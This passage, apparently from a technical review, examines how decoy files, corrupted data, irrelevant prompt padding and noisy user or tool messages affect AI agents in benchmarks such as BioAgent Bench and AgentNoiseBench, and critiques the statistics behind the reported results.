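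This search by name can miss code that loads a file without naming it, by loading every file whose name fits a pattern. The *E. coli* genome got into the comparative-genomics analysis this way, so Fa and colleagues evidently caught at least one such case. But the search could have missed others, so two out of ten may be an undercount.

The decoys also vary in how tempting they are. The giab decoy has a plausible name, one digit away from that of the real sample, NA12878. The evolution decoy contains no biological information, so an agent could reject it as broken without working out that it was irrelevant. The beluga genome is an odd choice of decoy because using it might have been sensible. Researchers looking for viruses in an animal sample often filter out the animal's own DNA first, and a beluga is a fairly close relative of a dolphin. Decoys that differ from the right file only in date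 or version would probably mislead more agents. DuMateBench tests decoys in office workspaces.

In the comparative-genomics task, the agent collected its inputs by matching every file ending in .genomic.fna, a common ending for genome sequences. The decoy had the same ending, so the agent analysed it together with the *Micrococcus* genomes. The prompt asks for a comparison of four *Micrococcus* genomes, so counting the files would have revealed the mistake. This is also one of the tasks in which the agent missed the corruption, apparently because it again used whatever sequences were in the folder without checking them.

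In the metagenomics task, the agent had to identify the bacteria in two environmental samples. The program Kraken does this by comparing short stretches of each read with a database of known organisms and labelling the read with the best match. It can only name organisms in that database. The agent used the viral database instead of a bacterial one, so Kraken could not have named any bacteria and would have left most of the bacterial reads unlabelled. Fa and colleagues attribute both failures to reliance on surface cues, such as a file name or whichever database was available.

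### How one extra genome shrinks the answer

To see how the *E. coli* genome affects the result, suppose the four *Micrococcus* genomes contain six gene clusters between them, and the agent has to list those present in all genomes.

| Gene cluster | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribosome protein | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| DNA-copying enzyme | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Yellow pigment | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
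| Cell-wall enzyme | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Sugar transporter | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Toxin | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – |

The correct list has five clusters, all except the toxin. With *E. coli* in the analysis, only the ribosome protein and the DNA-copying enzyme remain. Adding a genome can never lengthen the list, because each cluster then has to pass one more test, and adding a distant relative shortens it the most. It also removes the most interesting entries, leaving two that reveal nothing particular about *Micrococcus*, because nearly all bacteria need ribosomes and have to copy their DNA.

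The wrong list is also hard to recognise as wrong, because its only errors are the three missing clusters. Both of its entries are present in all four *Micrococcus* genomes, so someone checking them one by one would find no mistake.

Even a genome from the same species can noticeably reduce the sequence shared by every genome in a comparison. Ozer, Allen and Hauser (2014), in *Characterization of the core and accessory genomes of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, compared twelve strains of a bacterium that infects people with weakened immune systems. An outlier strain, PA7, lacked 436,000 bases of DNA that the other eleven shared, including the gene for exotoxin A, a characteristic feature of the species. The missing DNA equaled about 7% of the sequence they eventually defined as common to the species. Ozer and colleagues therefore counted any sequence found in at least eleven of the twelve strains.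 An agent with four genomes and one decoy could likewise count clusters found in four out of five, but leaving out the *E. coli* file would be simpler and more accurate.

### What ten single trials can support

Fa and colleagues ran each task once per condition and describe the results as suggestive. If the trials were independent tests of the same ability, noticing 7 of 10 corruptions would be compatible with a true detection rate of about 35% to 93% (95% confidence interval), and avoiding 8 of 10 decoys with a true rate of 44% to 97%. The corruption trials are not independent, though, because six of them use the same damage. Counting each kind of damage as one observation gives two detections out of five, with an interval of roughly 5% to 85%.

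GPT-5.2's answers varied so much on undamaged data that a second run could easily have gone differently. A different file pattern might have left out the *E. coli* genome, and a different choice in another task might have let in a decoy. The results are good evidence that these failures happen, but they don't show how often, and they can't support a comparison between agents.

The scoring also depends on how people read the traces. Human reading was a better method here than the automatic grader, which gives more weight to completed steps than to correct results, but readers can disagree. If an agent remarks that a file "looks unusual" and moves on, one reader might count that as a detection and another might not. Fa and colleagues do not report having two people score the same traces independently. They also do not report how often agents raised false alarms on intact data.

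## BioAgent Bench: padded task prompts

For their third perturbation, Fa and colleagues left the data intact and put a long background text before each task's prompt. According to the conference version of their paper, the agent in all three perturbation tests was GPT-5.2 in Codex CLI. The agent ran each padded task once.

The original prompts are two or three sentences long, and the padding adds between 808 and 1,877 words. The metagenomics request, for example, is 34 words long. The agent has to classify the microbes in two samples, estimate their relative abundances and write a CSV table with five named columns. With 871 words of padding in front, the request makes up less than 4% of the prompt. The padding explains what metagenomics is, what a taxon is (a named biological group, such as a species or a phylum), why relative abundances must add up to 100%, and how extra nutrients can change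 a microbial community. Fa and colleagues describe such text as task-specific but irrelevant. It is on topic but should add nothing the agent needs, so its result should stay the same.

### Ten changes and their average

The table lists the tasks from the shortest padding to the longest.

| Task | Words added | Change in completion rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| transcript-quant | 808 | 0 |
| deseq | 832 | −100 |
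| metagenomics | 871 | −100 |
| single-cell | 958 | −100 |
| giab | 1,066 | −20 |
| evolution | 1,070 | +75 |
| alzheimer-mouse | 1,271 | −12.5 |
| viral-metagenomics | 1,362 | 0 |
| cystic-fibrosis | 1,452 | 0 |
| comparative-genomics | 1,877 | −20 |

The ten changes add up to −277.5 points, a mean of −27.75. Fa and colleagues write that agents completed 28% fewer steps than on the unpadded prompts, but the figure is a drop of 28 percentage points. GPT-5.2 averaged 92.5% on the unpadded prompts in this harness, so the relative drop is 27.75/92.5, or 30%.

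The average is a poor guide to the result on any one task. Scores fell to zero on three of the ten tasks and rose by an average of 3.2 points on the other seven. That rise came entirely from the evolution task. Scores on the other six fell by an average of 8.75 points, though three of those six did not fall at all.

The smaller losses may not be caused by padding. A fall of 20 points could be one missed step out of five, and a fall of 12.5 points one out of eight. The grader, GPT-5.1, sets the number of steps in a task separately for each trial, which could by itself produce differences of this size. The evidence that padding does harm therefore comes mostly from deseq, metagenomics and single-cell.

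### The task that improved by 75 points

Irrelevant text is unlikely to make an agent much better at finding mutations in *E. coli*, so a bad clean run is a more plausible reason for the 75-point gain on the evolution task. The clean score must have been 25% or lower, because a completion rate cannot exceed 100%.

GPT-5.2's overall average narrows this further. Its ten clean scores average 92.5%, so they add up to 925. If the padding test used those same runs as its baseline, the other nine tasks contributed at most 900, so evolution scored at least 25%. Combined with the earlier upper limit, this would mean evolution scored exactly 25% and every other task scored 100%. The rest of the table is consistent with this, because no other task improved.

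Nine tasks therefore started at the maximum score and could only stay level or fall. If a padded run on one of them failed through bad luck, the failure counted as damage from the padding, and good luck could not offset it because no score could rise above the maximum. On the evolution task, the bad luck came in the clean run, which lowered the measured average loss. If that run had also scored 100%, the average loss would have been 35.25 points instead of 27.75. The same run shows that this agent can miss three-quarters of a task without any padding.

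### How the collapsed runs ended

In the runs that fell to zero, the agent repeatedly restated the task, superficially reworded the instructions and then stopped early without producing any substantial intermediate files. Fa and colleagues had seen the same behavior in weaker, open-weight models.

An agent can end its own trial this way because a typical harness treats a reply without a tool call as the end of the job. If the model writes that it will now classify the microbes in both samples but doesn't call a tool, the trial ends.

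OpenAI had already documented a similar problem in related models, which could stop after only describing the work. The *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide* (2025) warns developers that asking for preambles, short messages about what the model is about to do, makes it stop before the task is complete. It also warns that "over prompting can reduce quality". The *Codex Prompting Guide*, written for later models, extends the warning about preambles to upfront plans and status updates, and its recommended system prompt has a rule against ending with only a plan. Both guides cover models tuned for Codex rather than the general-purpose GPT-5.2, and their warnings about stopping early concern requests for such messages and plans, not background text.

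GPT-5.1, the predecessor of GPT-5.2, also did badly in Codex CLI without any padding. It completed only 38.5% of the steps, against 74.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex, the version tuned for that harness. Fa and colleagues do not say how GPT-5.1 failed. If it tended to stop early, padding may have brought back a weakness that GPT-5.2 had mostly lost.

### Did the padding change the request?

A padding test measures distraction only if the added text doesn't change the request's meaning. The metagenomics padding, which Fa and colleagues print as their example, may change it.

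Its last sentence describes some general properties of environmental samples as background, "not instructions to perform any specific procedure". The actual request follows directly. The disclaimer covers only the background facts, but an agent could misread it as a reason not to run an analysis. Metagenomics is also one of the three tasks on which the agent completed no steps.

The padding also calls the job a "report" and an exercise in summarizing and comparing the two communities, which sounds more like writing than like running software on millions of reads. A model that followed this description might well write a few paragraphs and stop.

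Two other details could change the answer without stopping the agent. The original prompt asks for "microbial taxa", but the padding narrows this to bacteria. Archaea are microbes but not bacteria, so an agent that followed the padding would leave them out. If archaea make up 5% of the classified reads and one bacterial phylum makes up 38%, dropping the archaea and recalculating the shares raises that phylum to 40% (38/0.95). The padding also mentions genus and family as common levels for reporting abundances, while the requested table has columns for kingdom and phylum. The completion rate might not fall in either case, because the agent would still run every step and write a table.

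GPT-5.2 may be especially prone to this kind of misreading. *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (Singh and Okcular, 2025), OpenAI's advice to developers, calls the model "prompt-sensitive" and says it follows instructions more closely than its predecessors. That should help when every sentence in the prompt is meant to guide the work, but it could hurt when a background paragraph contains remarks that sound like instructions. The guide also includes a sample instruction not to rephrase the user's request unless that changes its meaning, so Singh and Okcular evidently thought developers might need to discourage rephrasing.

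This is a good but untested explanation for metagenomics. The paper doesn't show the padding for deseq or single-cell, which may not contain similar remarks. The agent might also have understood the metagenomics request and stopped for another reason. Reading its messages would help, since a reply such as "no procedure is required" would be strong evidence that the disclaimer caused the failure.

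### Could the extra text be a distraction?

Fa and colleagues attribute the failures to the extra text distracting the model from a request it would otherwise carry out. Length alone explains their results poorly. The three tasks whose scores collapsed had three of the four shortest paddings, while one of the two longest paddings lowered the score by 20 points and the other didn't lower it at all. Even 1,877 words is only about 2,500 tokens, and Singh and Okcular's advice for long inputs starts at around 10,000 tokens. Other researchers have used much longer padding.

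The subject of the padding could matter more than its length. A page about microbes shares many terms with the request, so it may be harder for the model to ignore than a page about, say, lighthouses.

*Signal or Noise?* (2026) shows how to separate length from content. The study tests "skills", reusable blocks of instructions that developers add to an agent's prompt, on web-development tasks. It compares prompts with no added block (C0), with the skill (C1), and with an irrelevant block of the same length (C2):

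effect of length = C2 − C0

effect of content = C1 − C2

Claude Sonnet lost 4.2 points with the skill, 3.3 from length and 0.9 from content. For GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, the added length did almost no harm, and the skill's content caused the loss. GPT-5.1 preceded GPT-5.2, so this is weak evidence that length did not cause the collapses in BioAgent Bench. But skills are meant to guide the agent, so a bad skill can do harm in ways that a background text cannot.

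Irrelevant content can also change an agent's behaviour when length stays fixed. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) replaced entries in a digest of the agent's earlier state with fabricated, unrelated ones, while keeping the format, position and length budget the same. The agent did more retrieval in all 20 runs, and its other work did not change. It may have been checking entries that contradicted what it already knew. By contrast, GPT-5.2 did almost nothing when its prompt was padded, so the two results probably have different causes.

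### Could it be chance?

One clean run and one padded run per task leave plenty of room for chance, especially with an agent whose answers vary as much as GPT-5.2's did on unchanged prompts. Counting only severe failures, there was one in the ten clean runs (evolution) and three in the ten padded ones. If padding had no effect and those four failures fell at random among the 20 runs, at least three would land in the padded group 29% of the time:

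(C(10,3) × C(10,1) + C(10,4)) / C(20,4) = 1,410 / 4,845 ≈ 0.29

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. On these numbers, chance is a perfectly reasonable explanation.

The repeat trials make it less so. In their conference slides, Fa and colleagues list 35 clean trials across nine tasks that produced tables they could compare, including four each for deseq, metagenomics and single-cell. With the failed evolution run included, one of 36 clean runs failed severely, compared with three of ten padded runs. The same calculation then gives about 3%.

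That figure assumes the 35 trials are all the repeats that Fa and colleagues ran. They left open-weight models out of the repeat test because too few of those models' trials finished, so apparently only finished trials were useful. If they also dropped unfinished GPT-5.2 trials, the clean failure rate would be higher than it looks. The calculation also assumes that runs are independent and that every task is equally likely to fail. Padding probably caused at least some of the collapses, but a few more trials could easily overturn that conclusion.

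### Runs that would separate the explanations

The obvious first step is to run deseq, metagenomics and single-cell ten times each with the original padding and ten times each without it, for a total of 60 trials. Failed trials would use little compute because the agent stops early. If metagenomics failed in nine of ten padded runs and in none of the unpadded ones, chance would be an unlikely explanation for that task. If it failed once or twice in each condition, there would be little evidence that padding causes the failures.

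A tester would need three more versions of the prompt to find the cause of a repeatable failure. The table shows the result expected under each explanation, where "fails" means that the agent fails clearly more often than it does with the request alone.

| Prompt | Length distracts | Related subject matter distracts | Padding changes the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | Works | Works | Works |
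| Original padding, then request | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Equally long text on an unrelated subject, then request | Fails | Works | Works |
| Original padding with its remarks about the task replaced by neutral biology of the same length, then request | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Only the remarks about the task, then request | Works | Works | Fails |

For metagenomics, the last version would include the disclaimer about procedures, the description of the job as a report and the narrowing to bacteria. If those few sentences alone stopped the agent, without the other 800 or so words, the problem would be a misleading prompt rather than an inability to ignore background. Both problems could also contribute. A disclaimer might do no harm in a short prompt, where the request is easy to see, but stop the agent when it follows several paragraphs of background.

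Ten trials of all five versions on the three tasks would take 150 runs. That would be enough to explain these failures, but a general claim about padding would need more tasks, each with several background texts.

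## Padding varied by length, content and position

BioAgent Bench used one background text per task, always before the request, so its results cannot separate the effects of length, subject and position. Other researchers have varied these factors separately, mostly on short questions but in one case on agent tasks.

### One irrelevant sentence

In an early study, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) padded each of 100 school maths problems with just one irrelevant sentence. In one problem, Jeanne needs to buy tickets for three fairground rides, and the added sentence gives the distance her neighbour travels to the bus station. The researchers varied the topic, names and numbers in the added sentences to build GSM-IC, a dataset of 58,052 problems, and tested models on a sample of 4,000.

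OpenAI's code-davinci-002, prompted to write out its reasoning, solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved every altered version for just 6 of the 100 originals. Accuracy was lower when the added sentences were on the problem's own topic (63.1%) than when they were on another topic (80.7%). Telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised accuracy to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. The loss is probably a little exaggerated, because Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved, so scores had little room to rise.

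Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later found in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* that irrelevant text affects both the steps a model chooses and its arithmetic, and that training on strong distractors helps.

The best models' average accuracy has since become much steadier when prompts are padded. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1.

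Results on individual questions were less stable. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 26 points, after a correction for chance, on the tenth of MMLU-Pro questions where padding hurt it most, but improved on other questions. Even 10 tokens of padding changed some answers. The affected questions differed from model to model, so they couldn't be identified in advance. A padding test with only ten tasks, like BioAgent Bench, could easily include too many or too few sensitive tasks. However, these models answered without a reasoning stage, and even a low reasoning setting made GPT-5.4 much more stable.

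### Agent tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) padded tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests and benign counterparts. Agents work on each task over several steps, using simulated tools such as a search engine. The study used the easiest version of each task, which gives step-by-step instructions and names the first tool to call. The table shows the results on benign tasks with random tokens placed after the task.

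| Model | Context window (tokens) | Benign tasks under random padding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Down 10 points at 200,000 tokens |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Down from 80% to 40% at 200,000 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Down to zero at 200,000 |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stable up to 10,000, the longest padding tried |

A large context window evidently does not guarantee that a model can use it. Grok 4 Fast had the largest window of the models tested but did worst. Its score dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and even 100,000 is only 5% of its advertised limit.

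DeepSeek-V3.1's loss of 10 points is harder to interpret because the stated padding of 200,000 tokens exceeds the model's 128,000-token window. Hadeliya and colleagues say elsewhere that they capped the padding at each model's limit, so the true length was probably shorter than stated.

Hadeliya and colleagues also compared four kinds of padding. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest with passages from fiction, then with text related to the task's category (mostly from Wikipedia), then with random tokens, and lowest with descriptions of other tasks. Grok 4 Fast showed no clear order. For both models, performance fell more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came after. The researchers suggest that padding after the task leaves a long gap between the instructions and the work, and that such gaps are rare in training.

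The comparisons of padding type and position are weaker evidence than the results on benign tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues made these comparisons only on harmful tasks, where refusing also lowers the score, and refusal rates shifted unpredictably with length. The padding made up of descriptions of other tasks also included harmful requests, so it may have provoked refusals rather than confused the agents.

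Even so, these results make length an unlikely cause of the collapses in BioAgent Bench. Its padding averages roughly 1,500 tokens, less than a hundredth of 200,000, and came before the request, the less damaging position in these results. The three tasks that fell to zero had only about 1,100 to 1,300 tokens of padding. GPT-5, an earlier model in the same series as GPT-5.2, handled about eight times as much.

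The comparison is inexact because AgentHarm's detailed instructions leave the agent much less to plan than a two-sentence request for a bioinformatics analysis does. *AgentPerturb* (2026), which includes redundant text in professional tasks, is closer to BioAgent Bench in one respect, because both use the same harness.

### Can length do harm without distraction?

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) splits each problem into its evidence and its question and puts up to 30,000 tokens between them, to separate the effect of length from that of distraction.

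Du and colleagues padded 1,000 multiple-choice problems from MMLU with essays. The small open model Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of the problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%, so failure to find the problem in the text could not fully explain the drop. When the researchers replaced the essays with blank spaces, the losses were generally smaller but still substantial. Accuracy also fell when they placed the evidence after the spaces, right next to the question.

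Finally, Du and colleagues masked the padding so that the model could not attend to it. The evidence and question kept their original position numbers, as if 30,000 tokens still lay between them. Llama lost 21.1 points on MMLU. The researchers conclude that input length alone lowers performance.

Larger commercial models lost fewer points in the test with blank spaces. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost between 0 and 7 points on the four tasks, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on school maths. The Claude figures are probably unreliable because two tasks have identical scores at every length, which looks like a copying error.

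In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) disputes the conclusion. Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked for the code. With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral text, such as random words, a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered correctly 96 to 99% of the time. When Liu masked the same text, accuracy fell to between 48 and 54%. Masking itself therefore lowers accuracy, probably because the model saw nothing like such a long gap in position numbers during training. Du and colleagues' results may show the same effect. On programming problems, Llama lost 50 points with masked padding and only 19.4 with visible spaces, although masking should have removed any remaining distraction.

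Liu's models often failed when the text included a statement that contradicted the evidence, for example by giving the river a different code. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models were right 97 to 100% of the time when there was no conflicting code and 25 to 52% when there was at least one. Statements in the same format about other things, such as another object's code, made little difference.

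The way models distribute attention offers an explanation. Each token gets a score for how well it matches what the model is looking for, and the evidence receives the share

a = e^s / (e^s + Σ e^(sⱼ))

where s is the score of the evidence and the sⱼ are the scores of all the other tokens. Suppose, for simplicity, that the evidence is one token with a score of 15 and the padding is 30,000 tokens with a score of 0. Since e¹⁵ is about 3.3 million, the evidence keeps 99% of the attention. Add one rival token that also scores 15, and the share falls to 50%. Length is not free in principle, however. If the evidence scored only 10, the same 30,000 tokens would cut its share to 42% without any rival.

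Liu measured this share in 126,473 trials. It explained 35 to 58% of the variation in the models' losses, while length explained 2 to 8%. Liu did not manipulate attention directly, so this correlation does not establish causation.

Finding a code is also much easier than reasoning. On MMLU questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 59.1% without padding, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. Blank space is therefore a poor substitute for harmless text, which weakens another of Du and colleagues' tests. Their result with essays still holds, but essays can distract the model. It is still unclear whether length alone harms reasoning, and Liu accepts that it might.

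There is little sign of such an effect at the lengths in BioAgent Bench. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) more than doubled the length of each item in a batch, from about 136 to 326 tokens, with little change in performance. Changing the position of the added text also made little difference.

To counter any harm caused by length, Du and colleagues have the model first recite the relevant material, then solve the problem from a new prompt containing only that material and the question. This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on school maths with 26,250 tokens of padding from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-5.2 also restated the task in its collapsed BioAgent Bench runs, but the padding was still in its context.

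### Related text in tool-using agents

The research on content fits one explanation for BioAgent Bench's collapses, that the padding changed the request. The metagenomics padding includes a disclaimer about procedures, which competes with the request to run an analysis much as a second code competes with the first. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested reference material containing text that resembled instructions, and found that it distracted larger models more easily than smaller ones. Greater general ability may therefore not protect against this kind of padding.

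Text that is merely on topic seems to do less harm. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) added several kinds of related but unhelpful text to school maths problems. Models attempted the problems either by reasoning alone or as agents with a calculator. The table gives the models' accuracy for two kinds of added text.

| Model and method | Original problem | On-topic background | Similar facts about someone or something else |
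|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, reasoning alone | 93.2% | 91.0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, calculator | 75.4% | 76.0% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning alone | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, calculator | 51.2% | 54.2% | 48.0% |

On-topic background is the closest match to BioAgent Bench's padding, and it did not lower either calculator agent's accuracy. Similar facts about another person or object lowered accuracy more, at least for models that reasoned without the calculator.

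The calculator agents did just as badly without distractors as with them, although Zhang and colleagues present their poor results as a weakness in the presence of distractors. On the original problems, GPT-4.1-mini scored 17.8 points lower with the calculator than when it reasoned unaided, and the gap was 12.6 to 15 points on the altered problems. Most of the gap must come from the way the agents used the tool.

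To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues added the parts of the tool system one at a time. GPT-4.1-mini's score fell 4.0 points when they added the tool-calling format, fell another 37.9 when they added the exchange with a dummy tool, and then rose 27.8 when they replaced the dummy tool with a working calculator. The 37.9-point drop probably overstates the effect of the exchange itself, because a model that relies on a calculator will do badly when the calculator returns nothing useful.

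### Paying for text that stays in context

Padding can make an agent more expensive to run even when it does not change the answer. A harness typically resends the accumulated context to the model at every step, so a background text of 2,000 tokens adds 120,000 input tokens to a job with 60 model calls, although many providers charge less for text they have recently processed.

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, studied this overhead in reusable agent skills. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks with different skills and with none. In 182 cases, the agent succeeded but used more tokens and more time than in a comparison run, and at least one of the two more than doubled. They attributed 46 of these cases to extra text in the context. In 43 of the 46, the extra text was the skill's main text, which stays in the context once loaded. In the other three,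 it came from supplementary files.

Extra work added more overhead than extra reading. In 114 of the 182 cases, the skill led the agent to do unnecessary work, most often repeated testing. Dong and colleagues selected these cases because something had gone wrong, so the counts show where the overhead comes from but not how often skills cause it.

They also examined 125 cases in which a skill made the agent fail. Only two involved a skill that did not suit the task at all. Far more often, the skill was on topic but led the agent to get a required detail wrong or leave it out. In one spreadsheet task, the agent calculated net exports as a share of GDP but did not multiply by 100 to get the percentage.

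Standing instructions can also save work. Many software projects keep a file called AGENTS.md that describes the project's organisation to coding agents. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that agents with such a file wrote 20% fewer tokens on average and finished 20% sooner. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no improvement in correctness for either of two agents, and cites an earlier study in which such files raised costs by more than 20%. A file can lower the total cost if it spares the agent a long search, but it raises the cost if it only repeats what the agent would quickly find.

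However, cutting context indiscriminately is risky. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine mostly older models on tasks with up to 32 dependent operations. When Mittal shortened the history the models could see, their success fell faster as the number of operations grew. Later steps could depend on that history because it recorded the models' own earlier work, whereas no step should depend on padding.

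## AgentNoiseBench: noise in user messages and tool results

Padding changes what an agent reads before it starts work, but agents also receive text from users and tools while they work, and some of it is vague, wrong or missing. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds five kinds of noise to user messages and five to tool results. The suite came out in February 2026, and the paper appeared at ICML later that year. The newest model tested was GPT-5.2, from late 2025.

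The tasks come from existing benchmarks. τ²-bench simulates customer service in areas such as retail and air travel, with a language model playing the customer. VitaBench covers food delivery, in-store services and travel. A third group, "Search", has questions that need facts from several documents. Those tasks have no user to talk to, so they get only tool noise. Each agent ran every task four times. Wang and colleagues count 24 models, but their main results have 25 rows. The rows cover 18 models, seven of which ran both with and without a reasoning stage.

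### How the noise generator works

In one task, a customer asks how many suitcases her flight reservation allows, and a tool returns a record showing one bag in economy class. A language model, the noise generator, rewrites messages like these. Wang and colleagues leave the generator's weights alone and tune only its system prompt:

1. They choose a strong model, such as OpenAI's o3, as a fixed reference agent.
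2. The generator follows its current prompt to add noise to a user message or tool result.
3. They measure how much worse the reference agent performs, and require that the task stay solvable.
4. They revise the prompt to do more damage and repeat the process.
5. They freeze the most damaging prompt and use it for every agent in the test.

In symbols, they look for

θ* = arg max L(A, G(x; θ)), subject to S(G(x; θ)) = 1

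where x is the original message, G the generator, θ its prompt, A the reference agent and L the agent's loss of performance. S is 1 if the task can still be solved and 0 if it can't. The chosen prompt, θ*, does the most damage within that limit.

The limit matters because otherwise the generator could delete the answer (a later suite, AgentPerturb, also uses solvable perturbations). It's hard to see how the limit works in some of the published examples. An incomplete record of the reservation still shows the bag count, and an agent can retry a failed call. But if a record wrongly shows first class and three bags, the agent can find the right answer only if another call or source supplies it. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they checked this.

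Freezing the prompt gives every agent the same noise generator but not the same noise, because agents that make different tool calls get different results before any noise is added.

On τ²-bench, o3 lost the smallest share of its score under both kinds of noise, falling from 0.70 to 0.57 with tool noise and to 0.68 with user noise. This is odd if the noise was tuned to hurt o3, which should then have lost at least as much as other models. Wang and colleagues name o3 only as an example of a reference agent, so they may have used another model for the tuning. If they did use o3, the tuning probably found general weaknesses rather than ones specific to o3, or had less effect than they intended.

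### A success rule that covers every step

An agent can reach the right result by luck after the noise has misled it. To exclude such cases, Wang and colleagues define a stricter success rule:

success = (v₁ × v₂ × … × v_T) × c

Each v is 1 if its step of the trace is valid and consistent with the task, and 0 otherwise. T is the number of steps, and c is 1 if the final outcome is correct. A single invalid step makes the product zero.

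This rule is harsher on long trials. If the grader wrongly rejects 2% of valid steps, a flawless trial passes 87% of the time with 7 steps (0.98⁷) but only 75% of the time with 14. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with AgentNoiseBench, found that noise raised the small model Qwen3-8B's tool calls per retail task from 7.1 to 13.9. With an increase like that, grading errors alone could lower the pass rate from about 87% to 75%, even if the agent made no mistakes. Wang and colleagues report neither the accuracy of their step grading nor which of their scores use the rule.

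### How much the noise cost

The table shows success rates for some of the models.

| Model | τ²-bench, clean | Tool noise | User noise | VitaBench, clean | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| o3 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
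| Qwen3-Max, reasoning | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-Max, no reasoning | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Noise reduced accuracy by an average of 20.8% in relative terms. On τ²-bench, GPT-5.2 lost 20 points (25% of its clean score) with tool noise and 9 points (11%) with user noise.

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. That is clearly true on τ²-bench, where tool noise cut the combined score of all 25 rows by 34% and user noise by 11%. On VitaBench the losses were much closer, at 23% for tool noise and 19% for user noise, and tool noise lowered the score more in only 14 of the 25 rows.

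AgentNoiseBench explains that noise in user messages does less harm than noise in tool results because a model can often guess what a confused customer means but cannot guess what a database record contains. The paper also suggests that the model playing the customer may be hard to control. If that model drifts back to clear requests, user noise will look milder than it is.

### Failed calls, contradictions and redundant text

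The next table gives an example of each kind of noise, taken from the suitcase task, and the average score on τ²-bench's retail tasks under that noise. Without noise, the average is 72%.

| Noise | Example | Retail score |
|---|---|---|
| User: ambiguous | The customer doesn't mention her reservation | 54% |
| User: contradictory | She thinks the limit is either one suitcase or three | 58% |
| User: topic drift | She also asks about meals and aisle seats | 62% |
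| User: redundant | She asks the same question three times | 64% |
| User: boundary probing | She asks if she can avoid the fee for an extra suitcase | 66% |
| Tool: failure | The reservation system returns an error | 32% |
| Tool: incomplete | The record leaves out the cabin class | 39% |
| Tool: erroneous | The record shows first class and three bags | 48% |
| Tool: misleading | A note says passengers can often bring extra bags | 52% |
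| Tool: redundant | The record includes timestamps and log numbers | 65% |

Failed calls did the most damage on retail tasks, although agents usually notice them. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran multi-step trials with one injected tool fault each. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Losing a tool altogether cut the share of trials that ended in the same state as a clean run from 63.3% to 39.9%, while a timeout or a wrong value made no clear difference. The clean figure is so low because two clean runs of the same task often end differently. An agent can retry after a timeout but can't retrieve information from a tool that is gone. The large losses from failed calls in AgentNoiseBench might therefore mean that many of the failures persisted when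 agents retried, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often retries worked.

AgentNoiseBench ranks contradictory requests as the most harmful user noise and says that ambiguity does limited damage, but its detailed results don't support this ranking. On retail tasks, ambiguity lowered the score more than contradiction did for all 17 model configurations. The two were almost equal on airline tasks, and contradiction was only slightly worse on in-store tasks. The paper also describes incomplete tool results as fairly mild, but they were the second most harmful tool noise on retail tasks and the most harmful on in-store tasks.

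On retail tasks, redundant text lowered scores by 7 or 8 points, much less than failed calls did. On airline tasks, however, redundant user messages lowered the average from 72% to 56%, about as much as contradictory messages did. The airline scores under user noise are all multiples of 1/48, which suggests that there were only 12 tasks with four trials each. If so, a single task can change a model's score by more than 8 points.

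The form of the irrelevant text also matters. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added irrelevant text to retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 74.8% to 70.4% with a random document, but to 40.0% with an unrelated chat history. The model may have mistaken the chat history for part of the current conversation.

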